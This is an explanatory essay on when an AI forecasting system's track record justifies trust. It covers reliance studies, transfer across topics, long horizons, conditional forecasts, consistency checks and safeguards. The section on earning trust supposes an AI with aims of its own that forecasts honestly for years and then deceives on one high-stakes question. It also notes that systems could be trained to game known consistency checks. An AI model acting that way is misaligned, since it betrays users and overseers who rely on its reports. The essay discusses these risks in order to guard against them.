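Telling people how accurate an AI is doesn't make them rely on it enough. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, told 27 people that an AI had been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37% to only 50%, though copying every answer should have brought them close to 76%. Adding explanations of the answers made people more confident but no more accurate.

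Information about the particular answer has helped people more, though not consistently. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy better when they saw its confidence or were asked questions that made them examine its suggestion, although they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. In Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle study, people who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for people who read its written explanation, but the study was too small to rule out chance. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, the written explanations worked best. People who read them corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors and got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 47% for people who saw probabilities.

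This is probably because people can check an argument in words but not a claim about a visual pattern. Most forecasts are more like the puzzles, because users can verify little in a persuasive paragraph about next month's ceasefire. So Plover's developer has more reason to show past results beside a new forecast than to add more reasoning.

For a new ceasefire forecast of 80%, the line beside it could read, "When Plover has forecast 80%, the event has happened 28 times out of 40. On wars and ceasefires, it has been slightly less accurate than the market price, which is now 65%." This shows users information from the calibration chart and the topic table while they are deciding, since they may never open the full page. Because the line applies findings on confidence displays to past frequencies, a developer should test it by showing it to a random half of users and comparing how often each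 half follows forecasts that turn out wrong.

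## How far a record supports trust on untested questions

Plover's record helps users judge a new ceasefire forecast because Plover has answered similar questions before. But none of its 240 resolved forecasts resembles what a user might ask next, such as whether the ceasefire will last ten years, whether sending peacekeepers would help it last, or whether to reopen a factory near the border. The record is still some evidence of how well Plover would answer these questions, since a system that can't forecast the next month is unlikely to forecast the next decade well. That evidence gets weaker as questions become less like the ones in the record.

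### Other topics

Some people who forecast AI's technical progress well did much worse on politics. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents and how large the biggest training run would be in 2024. Its political and cultural predictions mostly didn't, including a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, is roughly on track technically, but it wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

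Nardo argues that technical forecasters did well by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, and that no such line shows how voters will react to job losses. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes mostly from one forecaster's claims.

AI systems' forecasting skill also varies by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving language models recent news improved their forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others, partly because the models gave rumours too much weight. A search tool that improved forecasts on economic questions could therefore worsen them on other subjects.

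The keeper of a large leaderboard can measure how well skill carries over between topics by checking whether forecasters who lead on one also lead on another. If forecasters who lead on economic figures have typically had a lead 40% as large on elections, Plover's lead of 0.020 on economic figures suggests a lead of about 0.008 on elections, before any allowance for luck.

### Longer horizons

Good Judgment points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Models that do well on these may not do well on long-range questions, and for one kind of question, the models that forecast best at short range forecast worst at long range.

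*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 30 language models on forecasting quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then collapse. One test used weekly measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The models received the first 12 weeks of each season and gave a range of likely values for later weeks. Models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks tended to forecast better two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The more capable models extended the rising curve further, so the top of their range was much too high when an outbreak ended.

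Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the effect at 20 weeks, but such hints didn't help with hyperinflation. When forecasting prices in 1980s Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

The effect didn't appear for influenza or for steady growth followed by a crash, so it isn't a general law about long horizons. But the usual scoring can hide it. In another test, on a simulated world, the more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but worse ranges. A record of yes-or-no questions could therefore lead a hospital to choose the wrong model for estimating how many beds it might need.

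*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers much longer horizons. It introduced AIRO, a dashboard that combines forecasts from four leading models. In September, the combined forecasts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute cites AI's parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench as a reason to trust these figures, saying it gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasts may now be the best available. That is weak support for a forecast about 2100, because no person or AI has a track record at that range. Experts on one of the institute's panels gave 2% for 2050, and no existing record can show whether their figure or AIRO's is more accurate.

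### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens first. AI systems were already weak on related questions in 2024, when Karger and colleagues compared them with superforecasters. Including questions that combined two events, such as whether both would happen, widened the superforecasters' lead over the best model from 0.026 to 0.054 in Brier score. In about late 2025 the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement, and a new benchmark should measure it in a few months.

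Records of conditional forecasts also grow slowly, because nobody can grade a forecast whose condition never comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, 100 questions yield about ten scores. Even when the condition is met, some forecasts would take centuries to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If AI gained those abilities tomorrow, ruling out a 1.5% yearly risk at the usual 5% level would take about 200 years without an epidemic.

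A conditional forecast can also be perfect and still mislead a decision-maker. Suppose an economy is equally likely to be weakening or healthy, and an interest rate cut always lowers the chance of rising unemployment by 10 points.

| State of the economy | Chance that the bank cuts | Unemployment rises after a cut | Unemployment rises without a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 80% | 70% | 80% |
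| Healthy | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Because the bank mostly cuts when the economy is weakening, unemployment rises in 60% of cases with a cut (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%) and in 40% of cases without one. A forecaster who says 60% and 40% will be perfectly calibrated. But a central banker who reads those figures as the effect of a cut will think that a cut raises the risk by 20 points, when it lowers the risk by 10.

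The remedy is to ask separately about weakening and healthy economies, which recovers the 10-point benefit. Real decisions involve more background facts, and ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. According to Alexander, at least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method will fail if the list of facts leaves out one that matters.

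### Observing causes in a strategy game

In the real world, nobody can see what would have happened without a rate cut. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the method.

1. Computer players run a game to turn 60, and the researchers save it.
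2. The forecaster reads a report on each civilization's cities, money, technology and history.
3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy, such as making one civilization a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury.
4. The forecaster learns of the change and predicts the state of the altered game up to 210 turns later.
5. The game runs on from the altered copy, and the researchers score the forecasts against what happens in it.

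Nine models all forecast the altered game better when they knew about the change, but such forecasts can still be poor. In a separate small test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions that included a condition that changed nothing, so the conditional wording evidently wasn't the problem. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. The model seems to have misjudged what the new government would lead to.

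Researchers can in principle see the full range of outcomes by replaying the same position in the game many times. But in the June 2026 version they scored each forecast against a single run, so luck still affected the scores.

Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting could be similar in Freeciv and the real world. That is a reasonable guess, but accuracy in the game only roughly tracks accuracy on real questions. Across 30 models, accuracy on the game's yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.43 with accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas real governments and companies adapt. A model that fails at causal questions in Freeciv probably deserves little trust on real ones, but success there is weaker evidence because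 the game is an easier test.

### Advice whose result nobody sees

Acting on advice can limit the evidence about how good it was. Suppose an AI adviser reviews 100 possible acquisitions for a company and recommends 20. The company buys those, and 15 do well. This 75% success rate doesn't show whether the adviser chose better companies than the 80 it rejected, because perhaps 60 of those, also 75%, would have done well too.

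If the company could buy a few of the rejected firms, chosen at random, it could compare them with the firms the adviser recommended. This kind of test is practical for small loans or job interviews, but not for acquisitions, and it is impossible for wars or marriages. The adviser could instead forecast outcomes that the company can observe whether or not it buys, such as each rejected firm's profits over the next two years. Those forecasts would test whether the adviser understands the firms, but not whether buying them would have worked.

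### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters' predictions about AI are a well-documented case of a good record failing to carry over to a new subject. They earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

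Both groups were badly wrong, but the experts gave the actual outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by about four to one on similar questions. This matters for forecasts from the same tournament that nobody can grade yet. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI as 2060 and the AI experts' as 2046.

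Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from a panel that the institute runs, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
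| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

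Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd isn't a neutral grader, because the comparison partly defends a 2025 essay in which Todd argued that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030. Many readers had accused that essay of repeating company hype. But Todd also reports personal misses, including a forecast that gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

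### A faulty method or one big surprise?

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to see no special problem here, and they have a good case. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. A sensible forecaster would have aimed between the fast and slow trends, as Todd often did. The fast trend continued, so every such forecast was too low at the same time. If ten questions about AI have errors with a correlation of 0.8, they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent questions. Had progress slowed, the same forecasters might have looked better than the company leaders. The leaders' accuracy also may not reflect skill, because people who always predict fast progress will look skilled whenever progress is fast, just as market gurus who are always bullish look skilled when prices rise.

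There are stronger reasons to think the method is at fault. The Olympiad forecast dates from 2022, so uncertainty about the 2024 trend can't explain it. Forecasters had plenty of time to learn from earlier misses, yet they still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. Bad luck that affected everyone equally wouldn't explain why superforecasters did worse than AI researchers on the same questions.

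One likely fault is starting from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for elections and ceasefires but gives low estimates for anything unprecedented. Another, according to Todd, is expecting constant gains when AI is improving exponentially. On a benchmark where AI improves at a steady exponential rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so people who expect the next gain to be two more points will fall further behind each time.

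Superforecasters will probably underestimate how fast AI's abilities improve, so it makes sense to adjust their estimates upward. Their forecasts of AI's effects on jobs don't need the same adjustment, because they have done well on those questions. It also isn't safe to assume that every steep trend will continue, because the models that did so on measles and hyperinflation made the worst errors. The keeper of a record can treat AI progress as its own category and score everyone against a rule that extends the recent trend on a logarithmic scale. After several more years, the scores would show whether forecasters have stopped underestimating AI progress.

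Users may be tempted to decide that a record doesn't cover a question because they dislike the forecast. Alexander supports a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. When he asked two AI forecasters about such a treaty, they gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that the question lay outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasters the first time they challenged his views. It is safer to write down which kinds of question a record covers before seeing the forecasts.

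### Consistency checks

Even when questions won't resolve for years, a tester can check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other. If it gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast must be wrong. A trader who could sell a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins, would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

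In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. They used ten kinds of check, one of which requires the chances of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both happening. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the first rule by a clear margin on 58% of questions from forecasting sites.

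They then compared the results with Brier scores on resolved questions. On one set of questions, the check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy, so more consistent systems were generally more accurate. But several checks had almost no correlation with accuracy, and on a set of questions written from news articles, the opposite-event check had a correlation of −0.36, meaning more consistent systems tended to be less accurate. The researchers tested only a limited group of models, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

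Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the opposite-event check but fails the conditional check, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second event given the first imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%. A careful forecaster can still pass every check with beliefs that are completely wrong. For example, a 5% chance that AI solves a Millennium Problem this year is consistent with a 95% chance that it doesn't, even if 5% is a bad estimate.

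Consistency is also easier to improve than accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a system that corrected its forecasts to make them more consistent, but found no reliable gain in accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both in a system that used GPT-5.1 and web search. They trained a small model to read the system's reasoning on a group of related questions and adjust the forecasts together. This reduced inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Another language model without this training removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse.

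Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding systems to distrust. Testers should keep the questions secret and change them often, because a developer who knows the checks can train a system to pass them.

### Earning trust on small questions

A record might also be a poor guide on a large question because someone chooses to deceive. An owner could run an honest forecasting service for three years, then publish one false forecast about a takeover and trade against the customers who believe it. A system with aims of its own could do the same without its owner's knowledge. The 2026 proposal for a site tracking public figures' predictions also raised this danger.

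A good record on ordinary questions is strong evidence against incompetence, and against a system that misleads people all the time. But lengthening that record doesn't lower the chance that a system will forecast honestly on those questions and mislead on the one that matters most. Suppose a buyer puts that chance at 2%. After 1,000 good forecasts on ordinary questions, it is still 2%, because an honest system would have produced the same forecasts.

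A forecast can also be slanted without any plan to deceive. Alexander mentions biased companies, governments that impose their views on AI systems, and accidental bias from training text. A bias about one country's government might never show up in a record made up mostly of forecasts about inflation and share prices.

A forecaster's errors would matter much more if its forecasts triggered regulation. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency build several AI forecasters with access to the code and research notes of every leading AI laboratory. Each would estimate the chance of disasters over the next one to 12 months if development continued as planned, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. These forecasters would run on models from the companies they were judging. Their false alarms would also be hard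 to detect, because if the regulator stopped a release, nobody would learn whether the disaster would have happened.

### Independent forecasters and limits on stakes

One safeguard is to ask several forecasters, as Bright Line Watch does about American democracy, because an owner who wants to mislead people on a large question would have to corrupt them all.

The forecasters' errors should not be closely correlated. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the errors of four forecasters have a correlation of 0.6, which is about what Kota found among models resolving questions, they are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation can never raise this above 1.7. A human forecaster who has not seen the AI's answer may add more than a fifth model would.

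Alexander suggests prediction markets as another safeguard. Rival systems would bet against a biased forecast and take its owner's money, and users could follow the market price without trusting any one company. This works well for next month's election but badly for a question about 2050, because few people will lock up their money for that long. It can't work for a question that will never resolve.

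A company can limit how much depends on a forecaster even if no one can tell whether it is dishonest. It could let Plover decide alone on stock orders that would cost less than $10,000 to reverse. For orders that would cost up to $1 million to reverse, it could require a second forecaster built on another developer's model. For anything larger or irreversible, managers could first make the case without the forecast, then treat the forecast as one more argument.

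Such limits also reduce the reward for cheating. If a forecasting business is worth $10 million to its owner, and a single false forecast could earn $3 million before it ruined the business, the owner makes more money by staying honest. The calculation has to include all the customers, because an owner could take a modest amount from each of a thousand companies at once. The incentive fails if the owner is about to close the business anyway, or if the system has aims that money doesn't affect.

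### When everyone trusts the same few

A public record encourages people to consult whoever ranks highest. This is usually sensible for one person making one decision, but when a whole society does it, people end up sharing the same errors. If ten advisers make independent errors of about 10 points each, their average will typically be off by about 3 points. If all ten have copied the same AI, their average will be off by about 10, and the minister they advise will mistake their agreement for confirmation.

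Reliance on a forecaster can distort its record. If enough traders on Kalshi follow Plover, the market price will move to match its forecasts. Plover's lead over the market will then disappear even if its forecasts are as good as ever, and when Plover is wrong, the market will be wrong too. A record keeper can reduce this problem by comparing Plover's forecast with the market price from before it was published, or with forecasts by people who haven't seen it.

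Advisers can write down their own probability before they look at the AI's, and log both. The minister can then see how many of the ten held that view before seeing the AI's estimate. After a year or two, the log will also show whose first estimates were more accurate than the AI's, and on which subjects.
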